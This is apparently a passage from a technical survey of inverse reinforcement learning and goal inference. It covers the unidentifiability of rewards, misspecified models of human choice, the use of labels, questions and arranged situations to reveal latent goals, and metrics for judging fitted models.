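The obvious reply is that the strange explanations are contrived and the observer should prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't work. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and argue as follows:

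1. Any planner and reward give back the policy in one short instruction, which is to apply the planner to the reward. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself.
2. A few short instructions turn the policy into any of the three strange explanations, so these are barely longer than the policy.
3. The strange explanations are therefore among the simplest that fit.
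4. Flipping both signs adds almost nothing, so the opposite of the true explanation is about as simple as the true one.

They argue, but don't prove, that the true explanation is more complex than the strange ones because it has to specify which of a person's choices are mistakes and how large each mistake is. In one experiment, thinking about an irrelevant number changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy includes both effects but doesn't identify either as an error.

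### What the argument assumes

The proof assumes a programming language in which the instructions it uses are short. This is a mild requirement, though someone could invent a language in which the true explanation is a single character. "About as simple" also allows some difference in length. If each extra bit of program halves an explanation's prior probability, ten extra bits make it about 1,000 times less probable. A language with maximising built in could therefore make it more probable that the pedestrian wants to catch her bus than that she wants to miss it. But that preference would come from the choice of language, not from anything she did. It also wouldn't rule out the first strange explanation, because she is a maximiser in that one too.

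A more important assumption is that the observer sees only behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, a poker player who holds a full house and has to call or fold. Only four tens would beat her, which is unlikely, but her opponent Bob is playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want money and have judged from the cards that she would probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his manner that he had the better hand. The two rewards are exact opposites in this situation. Someone who could read the procedure in Alice's head might see whether she was using the cards or Bob's manner, provided they knew what each part of the procedure stood for.

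People judge what others want all the time, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simple explanations and don't come from observation. They call these assumptions normative because the assumptions specify what counts as roughly rational and which rewards are likely.

In simple cases, modest assumptions resolve much of the ambiguity. The probabilities in a single noisy-rational choice depend only on β times Q, so β = 1 with one reward and β = −1 with its opposite give the same probabilities. Assuming β is positive, meaning that people do better than chance at getting what they want, rules out the opposite reward. Assuming β is the same in two decisions lets us compare the differences in value between their options. If the pedestrian takes her preferred option 73% of the time in one decision and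 88% in another, the second difference is twice the first. However, if she was tired during the first decision and her β was half as large, the two differences are equal.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts Armstrong and Mindermann's argument and avoids the problem it raises by collecting behaviour on tasks whose rewards are known. A program can then learn how behaviour relates to reward. The method still assumes that this relation holds in new tasks, which is a much weaker assumption than assuming the agent is rational.

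### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

Whatever an observer assumes about how people choose will be at least slightly wrong. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that a slightly wrong model of a person can lead to a very wrong inferred reward, but that this can't happen under an extra condition.

In both proofs, the reward depends on an unknown parameter θ. The observer has a model of how a person would act for each θ and picks the θ that makes the recorded actions most probable. The model's error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the person's real policy to the assumed one.

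The bad result applies to continuous actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any data set and any assumed model, there is a possible person whose policy differs from the model by as little as we like and whose most probable actions are the recorded ones, but for whom the squared error in θ is more than half its maximum.

Their example has a single choice of a number between 0 and 1. Someone with θ near 1 prefers high numbers, and someone with θ near 0 prefers low ones. Suppose the observer records one choice, 0.99, and infers that θ is close to 1. In fact θ is close to 0, and the person acts as the model predicts except for an unusual preference for numbers extremely close to 0.99. Suppose this preference makes the probability density a billion times higher than the model predicts within an interval one trillionth wide. The person picks a number from that interval only about once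 in 1,700 choices, so the divergence between the model and the person's behavior is only about 0.01. But the observer's inference depends on the density at the recorded number, which the model underestimates by a factor of a billion.

The example also shows why the result is less alarming than it sounds: the proof constructs the person after seeing the data. A second recording of the same person would almost certainly fall outside the interval. Hong and colleagues call the construction adversarial and think it unlikely in practice.

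The good result requires strong log-concavity. This means that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against θ, curves downwards everywhere at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature c. Roughly, an action that loses its appeal as θ rises can't regain it later. If raising the reward for chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further mustn't bring vanilla back. Under this condition

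expected squared error in θ ≤ (2 / c) × D

where D is the divergence at the true θ, averaged over the states the person visits.

Suppose there is unlimited data and the model's score is its average negative log probability for the person's actions, so lower is better. At the true θ, this score is exactly D above the lowest score any model could get, so the best-fitting θ can beat the true one by at most D. Log-concavity makes any θ at a distance e from the best fit score worse than it by at least (c/2)e². When e is the true θ's distance from the best fit, (c/2)e² therefore can't exceed D, which gives the bound.

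The fork example illustrates the bound numerically. Let θ be the difference in value between the paths. Suppose θ is really 1, the car assumes β = 1, and the pedestrian's real β is 0.9. She turns right 71% of the time, while the model predicts 73%, so D is 0.001. If the car considers only values of θ that keep both probabilities between 10% and 90%, then c is 0.09 and the bound allows an error of up to 0.15. The car infers that θ is 0.9, an error of 0.1. If behaviour barely depended on the reward, c would be close to zero and the bound would be very loose.

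Log-concavity can fail in ordinary situations. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which going up from the centre is best when the unknown reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Their bounds for particular biases can also be too loose to use. Under one of them, D grows at most in proportion to the error in the assumed discount factor. With five actions, rewards up to 3, an assumed discount factor of 0.98 and a real one of 0.9, that bound is 1,200, whereas the squared error in their grid experiments can't exceed 4.

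The experiments are therefore the better evidence. In three small grid worlds, a simulated person headed past lava and a smaller, nearer reward to a goal whose value the observer had to infer. Hong and colleagues made the person short-sighted, or overconfident about moving in the intended direction, while the observer assumed noisy rationality. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the observer had to infer the position of the landing pad from simulated pilots who misjudged their engines or hadn't finished learning. In all these tests, the error in the inferred reward rose gradually with the divergence.

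They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander with simplified controls. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers shifted the assumed model from a near-optimal pilot towards a policy cloned from these recordings, the inferred position of the landing pad became steadily more accurate. This is encouraging, but they improved the model by using the players' own recorded behaviour. A researcher who adds one bias at a time to a model of people may not get such steady progress.

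### When it is wrong in kind

Small errors are tolerable, at least in simple tasks, but some people are far from noisily rational. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a myopic person, who looks only a few steps ahead. Suppose a reward of 1 is three steps away, a reward of 3 is eight steps away, and the person plans four steps ahead with β = 2. She doesn't consider the far reward, so she heads for the near one with probability 0.88. An observer that knows the near reward is 1, and assumes she is noisily rational and can see both rewards, will conclude that the far one is worth 0 to her and become more certain of this with more data.

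In simulations with many kinds of bias, Chan and colleagues found that wrongly assuming noisy rationality could be worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior. This is consistent with the bound from Hong and colleagues, which grows with the divergence and so guarantees little when the divergence is large. Chan and colleagues also found that the observer often did much better when it assumed the right type of bias, even to the wrong degree.

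A bias can even help an observer that models it correctly. In a driving task with four possible rewards, simulated drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way whatever their reward was. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead merged under some rewards but left the road to overtake under others. An observer with the correct model learned almost nothing from the far-sighted drivers, and its probability for the true reward stayed at about 25%. When it observed the short-sighted drivers, that probability typically reached about 50%.

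An observer can also be wrong about which options the person considered. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) imagine a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one she notices. A robot assumes that she also saw the cheaper, larger packet next to it. Suppose the robot starts out thinking she is equally likely to prefer flashy packets or good value, and expects people to take the packet they prefer 88% of the time. After three such purchases, it is more than 99% sure that she prefers flashy packets. But she considered only one packet each time, so her purchases are not evidence for either preference.

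Freedman and colleagues simulated five kinds of mismatch between the options a person considers and those a robot assumes she considers. The typical mismatch caused no loss because it didn't change the robot's plan. But one kind had an average loss of 2.06, compared with 0.23 or less for the other four. In that kind, the best option was on the robot's list but not the person's, and the person's list also included options missing from the robot's. Her choice could therefore be the worst option on the robot's list. In one case, she took a long route through lava because her only alternative was slightly worse. Every other route on the robot's list was shorter and had less lava, so the robot inferred that she preferred long routes and lava.

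They suggest giving the robot a generous list of options, which makes this worst case less likely. It wouldn't help with the peanuts, where the robot's list was already too long.

### Modelling the bias instead of the noise

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) says the standard models of choice are well known to be wrong in most applications. Its successor, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), derives exact conditions that determine which errors each popular model tolerates. It also says that nobody is likely ever to remove ambiguity and misspecification completely, except perhaps in very narrow domains. Better algorithms don't change this. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes rewards much easier to compute, but notes that if the assumed model of choice is wrong,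 the computed reward may not be the agent's own, even though it is still well defined.

Recent work has therefore tried to replace the single constant β with something closer to how people decide. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which deals with training language models on human feedback, lets β depend on the responses people are judging. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives a person a separate β for each feature of a task. It fits one set to her first demonstrations and another to those she gives after the robot has asked about something specific, because the question changes what she attends to but not her reward.

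*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) infers the bias itself. In its simplest test, a simulated driver crosses a grid with parked cars and patches of ice. She loses 100 points for hitting a car, and on ice her car slips sideways 40% of the time. Suppose she crosses ice between two parked cars when a detour would lose her only a few points. If we assume she sees everything, we have to conclude that she hardly minds crashing, but if we model her attention, we can conclude that she didn't notice the ice, in which case a warning would help her.

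Even an observer that knows what kind of bias to look for may be unable to detect it. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who repeatedly chooses between options with unknown success rates and learns from the results. The observer sees the choices but not the results. Suppose two drones succeed 80% and 50% of the time, and the user notices only half of all successes. To her, the drones seem to succeed 40% and 25% of the time. Her choices then have the same probabilities as those of an unbiased user who starts with the same beliefs and whose drones really do succeed 40% and 25% of the time. Three methods of classifying simulated users of this kind from up to 800 choices per user were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. An observer that also saw the results could tell the users apart.

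Biechy and colleagues then let the observer intervene by making an option fail on purpose. This exposes confirmation bias, where a user discounts the failures of an option she already trusts. A biased user keeps choosing a failing drone after an unbiased user would have given up on it. In their simulations, 16 rounds were enough to separate the two kinds of user almost completely if the observer could dictate which drone to use, and 27 if it couldn't. The test doesn't identify a user who misses half of all successes, because she notices failures as well as an unbiased user does. It is still an open question whether choices alone could ever reveal confirmation bias. Biechy and colleagues don't recommend the test for everyday use. They expect 16 failures in a row would make a real user lose trust, and they say fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited.

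## Adding information beyond observed behaviour

Biechy and colleagues could detect confirmation bias only by deliberately making options fail, because the users' choices did not reveal it. An observer also has less intrusive ways to learn what is missing from traces. Auxiliary input is any information about an agent beyond its traces, and different kinds rule out different rival models.

| Auxiliary input | What it can rule out | What it costs |
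|---|---|---|
| How the world responds to actions | Rewards that treat bad luck as something the agent wanted | Measuring the task or building a simulator |
| How latent states change | Models that confuse slips with changes of mind | Expert effort, and more data won't correct a false assumption |
| Times at which a goal changed | The same, plus goals that begin or end at the wrong moment | Somebody has to notice and report each change |
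| Labels of latent states | States that are duplicated, swapped or tied to the wrong habit | Interruptions, and labels may be false |
| Answers to chosen questions | Every candidate model that implies a different answer | Fewer interruptions, but the agent must understand the question |
| Arranged situations | Every candidate that predicts the wrong action there | Some control over the task, and sometimes the agent's patience |

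### How the world and the mind change

Builders often know Ts, the dynamics of the visible state, but Ts adds no evidence about a goal once the observer has recorded the actions. If the sensors miss an action, Ts helps the observer infer it. For example, a pedestrian who is now one square further right must have stepped right. A reward-based model also needs Ts to work out where each action was likely to lead.

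Knowing Tx, the dynamics of the latent state, helps much more. In their 2022 study of teams, Seo and Unhelkar tested their method, BTIL, on the box-carrying task and on Cleanup, where Alice and Rob collect bags light enough for one person. In simulations of Cleanup, an observer given a completely random policy and no knowledge of Tx inferred Alice's target wrongly at 78% of time steps. Given the same policy and the true Tx, it was wrong at 18%.

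Tx also affected how much BTIL gained from unlabelled traces. In the simulated box-carrying task, the researchers added 180 unlabelled traces to 20 labelled ones. This halved the error in inferring Alice's target if BTIL knew Tx but hardly changed it if BTIL had to learn Tx, even though the fitted policy improved in both cases. (Cleanup was kinder. There the extra traces cut the error from 0.54 to 0.42 without any knowledge of Tx.)

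Almost nobody can write down a complete Tx. For one team member in the box-carrying task, the full table has 1.37 trillion entries, and Seo and Unhelkar had to drop one of its inputs to fit it in memory. Unhelkar, Li and Shah also identify the effort of specifying a model's parameters as the practical obstacle for robot developers in *Semi-Supervised Learning of Decision-Making Models for Human-Robot Collaboration*. An expert can usually offer only a fragment, such as "people rarely change their minds while carrying something".

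### Noisy reports and partial knowledge

Unhelkar and Shah designed their 2019 fitting algorithm, constrained variational inference, to use such fragments. It still alternates between inferring latent states and re-estimating probabilities, but accepts two additional inputs.

One kind of extra information is a list of times at which the latent state changed, which may contain mistakes. The algorithm treats these reports as observations, alongside the visible states and actions, so a report shifts the probabilities of the latent states without settling them. For example, the agent in the line world moved right, right and left. From the moves alone, the probability that its goal was the left end at the last move was 0.53. Suppose someone watches for changes of goal, and reports a change 90% of the time when there is one and 10% of the time when there isn't. For each pair of successive goals,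 the observer multiplies the probability it already had by the probability of the report, or of no report, given that pair. If a report arrives between the second and third moves, the probability of "left" rises to 0.89. If none arrives, it falls to 0.25, because the step to the left was probably a slip.

The other input is partial knowledge of Tx. The fit describes each row of Tx by Dirichlet counts, here one for keeping the goal and one for switching. With prior counts of 1/2, the same three moves bring the counts for the goal "right" to about 1.85 for keeping and 0.97 for switching. This puts the chance of switching at 34%, which is high for an estimate based on a single ambiguous step. If an expert knows that the agent switches at most once in ten moves, the observer can require the switching count to be at most a ninth of the keeping count. Each round of fitting then searches for the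 best counts that satisfy this constraint.

The reports may contain mistakes, but the fitted model must satisfy the constraint. If an expert supplies a false constraint, the model has to explain the behaviour some other way. For example, an observer that assumed fixed goals concluded that the bricklaying agent B was careless.

### People who marked their destinations

Seo and Unhelkar also collected labels from 33 participants, who played Alice on a web page while a program played Rob. The participants marked the box, bag or drop-off point they were heading for. The researchers fitted BTIL to two thirds of the traces and measured, on the remaining third, how often its inferred destination differed from the marked one.

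| Share of traces with labels | Error, box-carrying | Error, Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| Random baseline | 0.72 | 0.77 |

A few labels help a lot. The 20% row corresponds to about nine labelled traces of box-carrying and 13 of Cleanup, and labelling five times as many reduced the error by only about 30%. But even with every trace labelled, BTIL inferred the wrong destination at nearly a third of the steps in Cleanup. This may be partly because a few steps towards either of two neighbouring bags look the same, and labelling old traces can't remove that ambiguity.

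The participants' true policies are unknown, so the table can't show whether BTIL's policy for them was right. It also measures agreement with what they marked, which may differ from what they intended if they marked it inaccurately.

### Whether labels are true, and whether asking changes behaviour

The interface paused the game and prompted the participant to choose a destination whenever five steps had passed since the last prompt, or when somebody picked up or put down an object. The scene was greyed out and the action buttons were disabled until the participant chose. Participants could also open the prompt themselves. It opened 14.9 times per trace in box-carrying, or about once every 4.6 steps, and 9.7 times per trace in Cleanup, or about once every 4.1 steps. Participants could pick up or put down an object only at the destination they had marked.

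This last rule makes it hard to mark one box and take another, so the labels at the moment of a pick-up are probably accurate. The labels for the steps in between are less certain, because someone who changes her mind just after a prompt and doesn't press the button may leave several steps wrongly labelled. Someone who is moving towards two boxes on the left but hasn't settled on either still has to mark one.

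The rule may also create the goals it is meant to record. Agent C tosses a coin to choose a goal colour before each brick, while agent D has no goal and tosses a coin to choose the brick. Ordinary traces cannot distinguish them, however many are collected, but labels seem to. C's stated goal matches its brick every time, while D's matches only about half the time if it invents an answer and then tosses its coin as usual. But if D can pick up only the colour it has just named, its answers will also match every time. The prompts would have turned D into an agent that chooses a goal and acts on it, and the observer's report that D has goals would be correct for that session.

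Psychologists have studied a milder version of this, the question-behaviour effect, in which asking people what they intend to do changes what they do. Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015) combined 116 tests in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* and found a small average effect (d = 0.24), meaning that people who were asked scored 0.24 standard deviations higher on average than people who weren't. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, the average person who was asked would score higher than about 59% of those who weren't. The effect was larger for students and for behaviours that are easy or socially desirable.

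Even this may be too high. Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016) note that two reviews of the effect had reached different conclusions, and they consider the case for using it in public health limited. The later *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, which updates an earlier review, reports an effect of 0.14 for students and 0.05 for everyone else.

These studies concern behaviours such as flossing and cancer screening, so they provide little direct evidence about a game that stops every few steps. Their participants were also free to act differently from how they answered, whereas the interface in the box-carrying task held participants to their answers.

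The effect could be much larger in such a game. To measure it, researchers could have some people do the task without prompts and compare the traces.

Researchers who study pilots and surgeons face a similar trade-off. *Measuring Situation Awareness*, a review of reviews, distinguishes freeze probes, which halt a task at unpredictable moments to question people about the situation, from real-time probes, which people answer while working. One popular real-time method lets people delay answering until a convenient moment. Both ideas would suit questions about goals, since an unpredictable pause is harder to prepare for and a deferrable question is less disruptive. However, researchers can check answers to a freeze probe against those of an expert with full knowledge of the situation, and no such expert exists for a private goal.

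An observer can still allow for false labels by treating every label as noisy, like the change reports. In the line world, if the agent says at the last move that its goal is the left end, and such statements are right 90% of the time, the probability of "left" rises from 0.53 to 0.91 rather than 1.

### Choosing what to ask

If questions take time or effort to answer, the observer should ask only the few most useful ones. *Learning Models of Sequential Decision-Making without Complete State Specification* (Unhelkar and Shah, 2018) illustrates why questions are needed with two commuters on a railway line with five stations, A to E. Alice wants to get to work at A or home to E. Bob thinks in terms of travelling inbound to the city centre at C, or outbound away from it. If both start at E and end at A, they take the same four trains, but Alice has one goal throughout while Bob changes from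 "inbound" to "outbound" at C.

The observer can't ask Alice or Bob "are you in state 2?", because they don't know how it numbers the latent states. Unhelkar and Shah therefore restrict the observer to questions about visible states and actions, of the form "can the latent state change when you take this action here?" For the train out of C towards A, the answer is no under Alice's model and yes under Bob's, so one answer is enough to distinguish the two models.

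With more candidates, the best question is the one that leaves the least uncertainty on average. If eight models are equally likely, a question that divides them four against four always leaves four. One that divides them one against seven leaves seven most of the time. The general measure is

value of a question = H(belief now) − Σ P(answer) × H(belief after that answer)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when one candidate is certain. In ten simulations of the railway, with the true model among the candidates, this rule needed 1.7 questions on average to find it, against 3.0 for random questions. In a harder test the observer had to generate the candidates itself and could ask four questions. It was then wrong about 1.6 combinations of station and action, compared with 4.7 without questions. If an answer contradicts every candidate, the algorithm generates new ones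 that agree with the answers so far, so a question can also reveal that the whole list was wrong.

The simulated commuters always understood the question and answered truthfully, but a real Bob might not. He planned the entire journey before he left, so he could honestly say that nothing changes at C. He would be describing his plan, but the observer would think he was describing the direction he has in mind.

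Unreliable answers also carry less information. *Active Inference for Interaction-Mediated Control of a High-Dimensional Robotic Arm* (2026) uses the same measure with six equally likely hypotheses about which two of four targets another agent wants. These hypotheses amount to 2.58 bits of uncertainty. A perfectly reliable yes-or-no answer supplies at most one bit, so identifying the correct hypothesis may take three answers. If answers are wrong 10% of the time, even the answer to the best question supplies only 0.53 bits.

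A robot must decide when to ask as well as what. BALI, the system in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025), helps a person cook without knowing which dish they have in mind. It asks when

H(belief about the goal) > C × log(number of plausible goals)

C is the penalty for interrupting, which is high just after a question and then falls steadily to a minimum. With four equally likely dishes, the robot asks as soon as C drops below 1. If one dish has a probability of 70% and the others 10% each, it waits until C is below 0.68. It might then ask whether the dish should be warm or chilled, which separates oatmeal from parfait.

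In 967 simulated sessions, BALI's best guess at the dish was right at 57.5% of time steps when it asked no questions. When it asked about two questions per session, its best guess was right at 75.2% of time steps with a small language model and 78.9% with a larger one. The benefit depended heavily on what else the robot knew: questions raised its accuracy only from 62.5% to 64.0% when it had a list of all 30 recipes, but from 68.4% to 95.0% when it also had many ways of making each recipe. The tests with people were three demonstrations with members of the research group.

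A language model can ask too many questions when it is left to decide whether to ask. *PACT* (2026), a study of robots that help with a series of tasks, found that a model prompted with a few examples often kept asking at a high rate, especially when the scene or the human partner changed.

### Arranging a revealing situation

An observer can sometimes distinguish rival models without asking anything, by creating a situation in which the models predict different actions. Agents A and B show how much less observation this can require. A keeps its goal but sometimes picks the wrong colour, while B never makes that mistake but may change its goal after each brick. Telling them apart took about 135 ordinary traces of three bricks each.

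Suppose the first brick the agent picks for each wall is cracked, so the robot takes it back and the agent has to choose again. B changes its goal only after laying a brick, so it picks the same colour again. A may pick a different colour, because it may have slipped the first time or may slip now.

| Next choice | A repeats the colour | B repeats the colour |
|---|---|---|
| The next brick, as usual | 68% | 68% |
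| A replacement for the cracked brick | 68% | 100% |

One mismatch rules out B. If the agent is A, a mismatch appears after about three walls on average. If it is B, each match multiplies the odds of B over A by 1.47, so twelve matches multiply them by about 100. A dozen cracked bricks therefore provide as much evidence as 135 ordinary traces. However, the robot would have to wait for bricks that really are cracked, or deceive its partner. The test also relies on knowing when B changes its mind. If B might do so each time it picks up a brick, it would also repeat the colour 68% of the time, and the replacements could not be used to distinguish it from A.

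*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) calls such situations critical decision points. To find them, a robot computes how far the action probabilities under each pair of goals differ, and adds up the differences:

M(s) = Σ D(π(a | s, g), π(a | s, g′))

The sum runs over all pairs of goals g and g′, and D is a distance between distributions. If D is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, and we compare the two agents instead of two goals, M is 0 for an ordinary second brick and 0.32 for a replacement.

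The robot in that study takes turns cooking with a partner. It looks a few moves ahead and prefers actions that are useful for many recipes and that lead to a critical decision point. For example, if the partner might be making a salad or a stew, the robot fetches the remaining ingredients that both recipes need. This leaves the partner to put the kale in the bowl or the pan, which reveals the recipe.

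In simulations with 30 recipes, which took 18.7 steps on average, this robot and its partner needed 0.70 extra steps. A robot that put more weight on gaining information needed 7.02 extra steps, because it often committed to the wrong dish. A robot that only updated its beliefs from what it saw, without steering its partner, needed 11.0 extra steps. The simulated partners were programs following valid recipes, each with a fixed goal from a list the robot knew. The physical trials were two case studies in which one of the researchers was the partner.

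A person's choices at critical decision points show which of the listed goals she has, provided that the policies attached to those goals are right. Differences between two ways of pursuing the same goal don't count unless they also help to separate that goal from another. A robot can therefore become certain that its partner wants stew while remaining wrong about how she decides what to do next. To test its model of how she decides, it would have to compare rival policies, as in the cracked bricks example.

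### Learning from a partner's reasoning

When the partner is a language model, researchers can record the reasoning it writes before acting and its internal activations as it writes, both of which are richer than a label. *TOM2VEC* (Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) uses both as auxiliary input during training.

Two copies of Qwen3-8B play a game together. One, the partner, writes out its reasoning, and the researchers select ten points along the text, including the start and the end. At each point they take the hidden state, which is the list of numbers the network uses to represent the text so far. The other copy sees only its own view of the game and produces ten such lists. Training adjusts this copy so that each of its lists points in the same direction as the partner's corresponding list, and does not reward it for winning. After training, it generates its ten lists without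 the partner's reasoning, before it reasons and acts.

The method, ToM2Vec, raised the average score in three Overcooked kitchens from 94.7 to 106.7. Training the model to write a summary of its partner's reasoning raised it only to 97.6. Giving the model its partner's actual intention and next action raised it to 117.7, so ToM2Vec achieved about half the gain from perfect information. ToM2Vec also improved scores with partners it had not trained with, by an average of 17.3 points with GPT-5.4 and by less with Gemma 4. In a negotiation game, the share of successful deals rose from 62% to 71%, but this could be due to chance (p = 0.078 in the paper's own test).

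Higher scores alone don't show that the model represents its partner. Sivakumaran and colleagues therefore also asked it multiple-choice questions with six options:

| Question about the partner | Untrained model | ToM2Vec |
|---|---|---|
| What does it believe you are trying to do? | 41.7% | 52.3% |
| What is it trying to do? | 53.0% | 62.3% |
| What will it do next? | 55.3% | 64.0% |

The correct answer to the last question came from the partner's next action. The answers to the first two came from asking the partner, so these scores measure agreement with a self-report, as in the box-carrying task. In a separate test of false beliefs, ToM2Vec's accuracy was 88%, against 74% for the untrained model. But taking the majority of three answers sampled from the untrained model also reached 88%.

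The hidden states are closer to the partner's internal workings than any destination label could be, but they still come from the text the partner wrote, which may not be what determined its action. Training also requires the observer and partner to share a base model, because the hidden states of different networks aren't directly comparable. All the partners were language models, and no similar recording exists for a human cook.

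## Testing whether a fitted model is faithful

Sivakumaran and colleagues had to test ToM2Vec with questions about its partner because higher scores in the kitchen didn't show what it had learned. The same problem arises with any fitted model, because it estimates a policy, latent states and how those states change, and no single score measures the accuracy of all three.

### What the scores measure

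Held-out likelihood is the easiest score to obtain, because it needs only traces that the observer kept out of the fitting. The model gives a probability to each action the agent actually took, based on everything visible beforehand. The score is the average negative log-likelihood (NLL), so lower is better:

NLL = −(1/T) × Σ log P(aₜ | visible states up to t, actions before t)

Suppose a model gives the four actions in a short trace the probabilities 0.5, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2. Its score is (0.69 + 0.22 + 0.22 + 1.61) / 4 ≈ 0.69. A model that gave every action a probability of 0.5 would score about the same, because the penalty for the 0.2 offsets the gain from the two 0.8s. Two models that agree on the probability of every trace always tie on this score, as bricklayers A and B did on pairs of bricks.

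The 0-1 action loss is the share of cases in which the model's most likely action is wrong. "Wrong" can mean that the agent did something else, or that a different action is most likely under the agent's true policy. When the agent is a person, researchers can only check what the person did. The loss doesn't depend on how confident the model was.

Unlike the action loss, the divergence between policies takes confidence into account. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true policy to the learned one, averaged over the combinations of visible and latent state. Suppose the pedestrian turns right at a fork with probability 0.6. A model that assigns this turn a probability of 0.9 has an action loss of 0 there and a divergence of 0.31. A model that assigns it 0.49 has a loss of 1 and a divergence of 0.02, so the two measures rank these models in opposite orders. Both measures compare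 policies with the latent state given, so neither tests whether the model can infer what the pedestrian wants.

Decoding error tests whether a fitted model recovers the agent's latent states. It is the share of steps at which the inferred state differs from the true one, also known as the normalised Hamming distance. If the observer fitted the model without state labels, it first has to match the learned states to the true ones. Suppose a pedestrian wants the right-hand stop for two steps and then the left-hand one for two, and the model decodes her states as 2, 2, 2, 1. Matching state 2 to the right-hand stop and state 1 to the left-hand one leaves only the third step wrong, so the decoding error is 1/4.

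| Step | True goal | Decoded state | If 1 is right and 2 is left | If 1 is left and 2 is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 2 | left (wrong) | right |
| 2 | right | 2 | left (wrong) | right |
| 3 | left | 2 | left | right (wrong) |
| 4 | left | 1 | right (wrong) | left |
| Error | | | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The better match gives an error of 0.25, and the model's only mistake is placing her change of mind one step late. A model that decoded left, right, left, left would also have an error of 0.25, even though that sequence contains two changes of mind.

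Choosing the best match also makes the model's error look smaller than it is. Someone who guessed all four states by tossing a coin would have an average error of 0.31 after matching, when it should be 0.5. The gap shrinks as the traces get longer but grows with the number of possible matches. Choosing the match on one set of traces and measuring the error on another is safer.

### The same action loss with different latent states

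Orlov-Savko and colleagues used three of these measures to compare the FAMM with earlier methods in their simulated worlds. In one test, the rescue worker had no drone, and her urgency and fatigue stayed the same throughout each trace. Every method learned from 100 traces, and the researchers measured decoding error on 100 others.

| Method | Labels | Divergence | Action loss | Decoding error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
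| Behavioural cloning | None | 2.21 | 0.18 | Has no latent state |
| InfoGAIL | None | 6.77 | 0.17 | 0.48 |
| AMM | None | 0.77 | 0.01 | 0.70 |
| FAMM | None | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| AMM | All traces | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| FAMM | All traces | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.22 |

Without labels, the AMM and the FAMM have the same action loss, but the AMM gets the worker's latent state wrong more than twice as often. InfoGAIL has by far the worst policy but decodes that state better than the AMM.

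The researchers measured action loss by comparing the most likely action in the learned policy with the most likely action in the true one. They did this for every combination of visible and latent state, and gave a square the worker hardly ever enters the same weight as one she crosses in every trace. A loss of 0.01 therefore doesn't mean that 99% of the model's forecasts came true. Suppose the worker is so tired that her four possible actions have probabilities 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. A model with the same most likely action has no loss for that combination, but she will do something else 60% of the time. Since fatigue only makes her choices more random, a model could also mix up all three fatigue levels without any action loss.

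The rows with labels are puzzling because an AMM can represent any behaviour that a FAMM can, so two models with equally good policies and the same Tx should decode equally well. Here the policies score the same, but the decoding error is 0.55 for the AMM and 0.22 for the FAMM. The gap may come partly from how errors are counted. If a model gets the worker's urgency right and her fatigue wrong, that is a full error when the combined state is scored, but half an error when each variable is scored separately. The published description of the score fits either method. Counting can't explain the whole gap, however, because the combined error is at most twice the separate one. The FAMM's combined error would therefore be at most 0.44 with labels and 0.62 without, still lower than the AMM's 0.55 and 0.70.

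### Refitting data from a known model

The researchers wrote the worker's true policy themselves, so their benchmark is a recovery test. Anyone can run one before collecting data from people, by simulating as many traces from a known model as the real study will have and comparing the fitted probabilities with the known ones. If the method can't recover its own model from simulated data, it can't be expected to work on real data. The amount of data matters a lot. If an experimenter simulates three-brick traces from bricklayer A and checks whether A's model or B's gives them the higher probability, A's does so about 72% of the time with 20 traces and about 93% of the time with 135.

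A successful recovery shows that the method works on agents who decide the way the model assumes. An experimenter can test what happens when agents decide differently by simulating one kind of agent and fitting the model of another. For example, fitting A's model to simulated two-brick traces from B would show in advance that such short traces make B look careless, so the experimenter would record longer ones.

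Orlov-Savko and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is the lack of human data. They used simulations because existing recordings of people rarely include the latent states, which are hard to label, or the person's policy, which nobody knows.

### Editing a belief or a desire

A simulation also allows a stricter test if the model has separate variables for what an agent believes and what it wants. A researcher can change either variable and check whether the model's forecast changes as the agent's behaviour would. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, did this with simulated pedestrians who walk to 24 places in six categories, such as places to eat and places to attend class. Each pedestrian has lasting preferences and beliefs about which places are open. All the places are open, so any belief that one is closed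 is false. For each trip, the pedestrian picks a category, then a place in it that it believes is open, and takes a nearly shortest path there.

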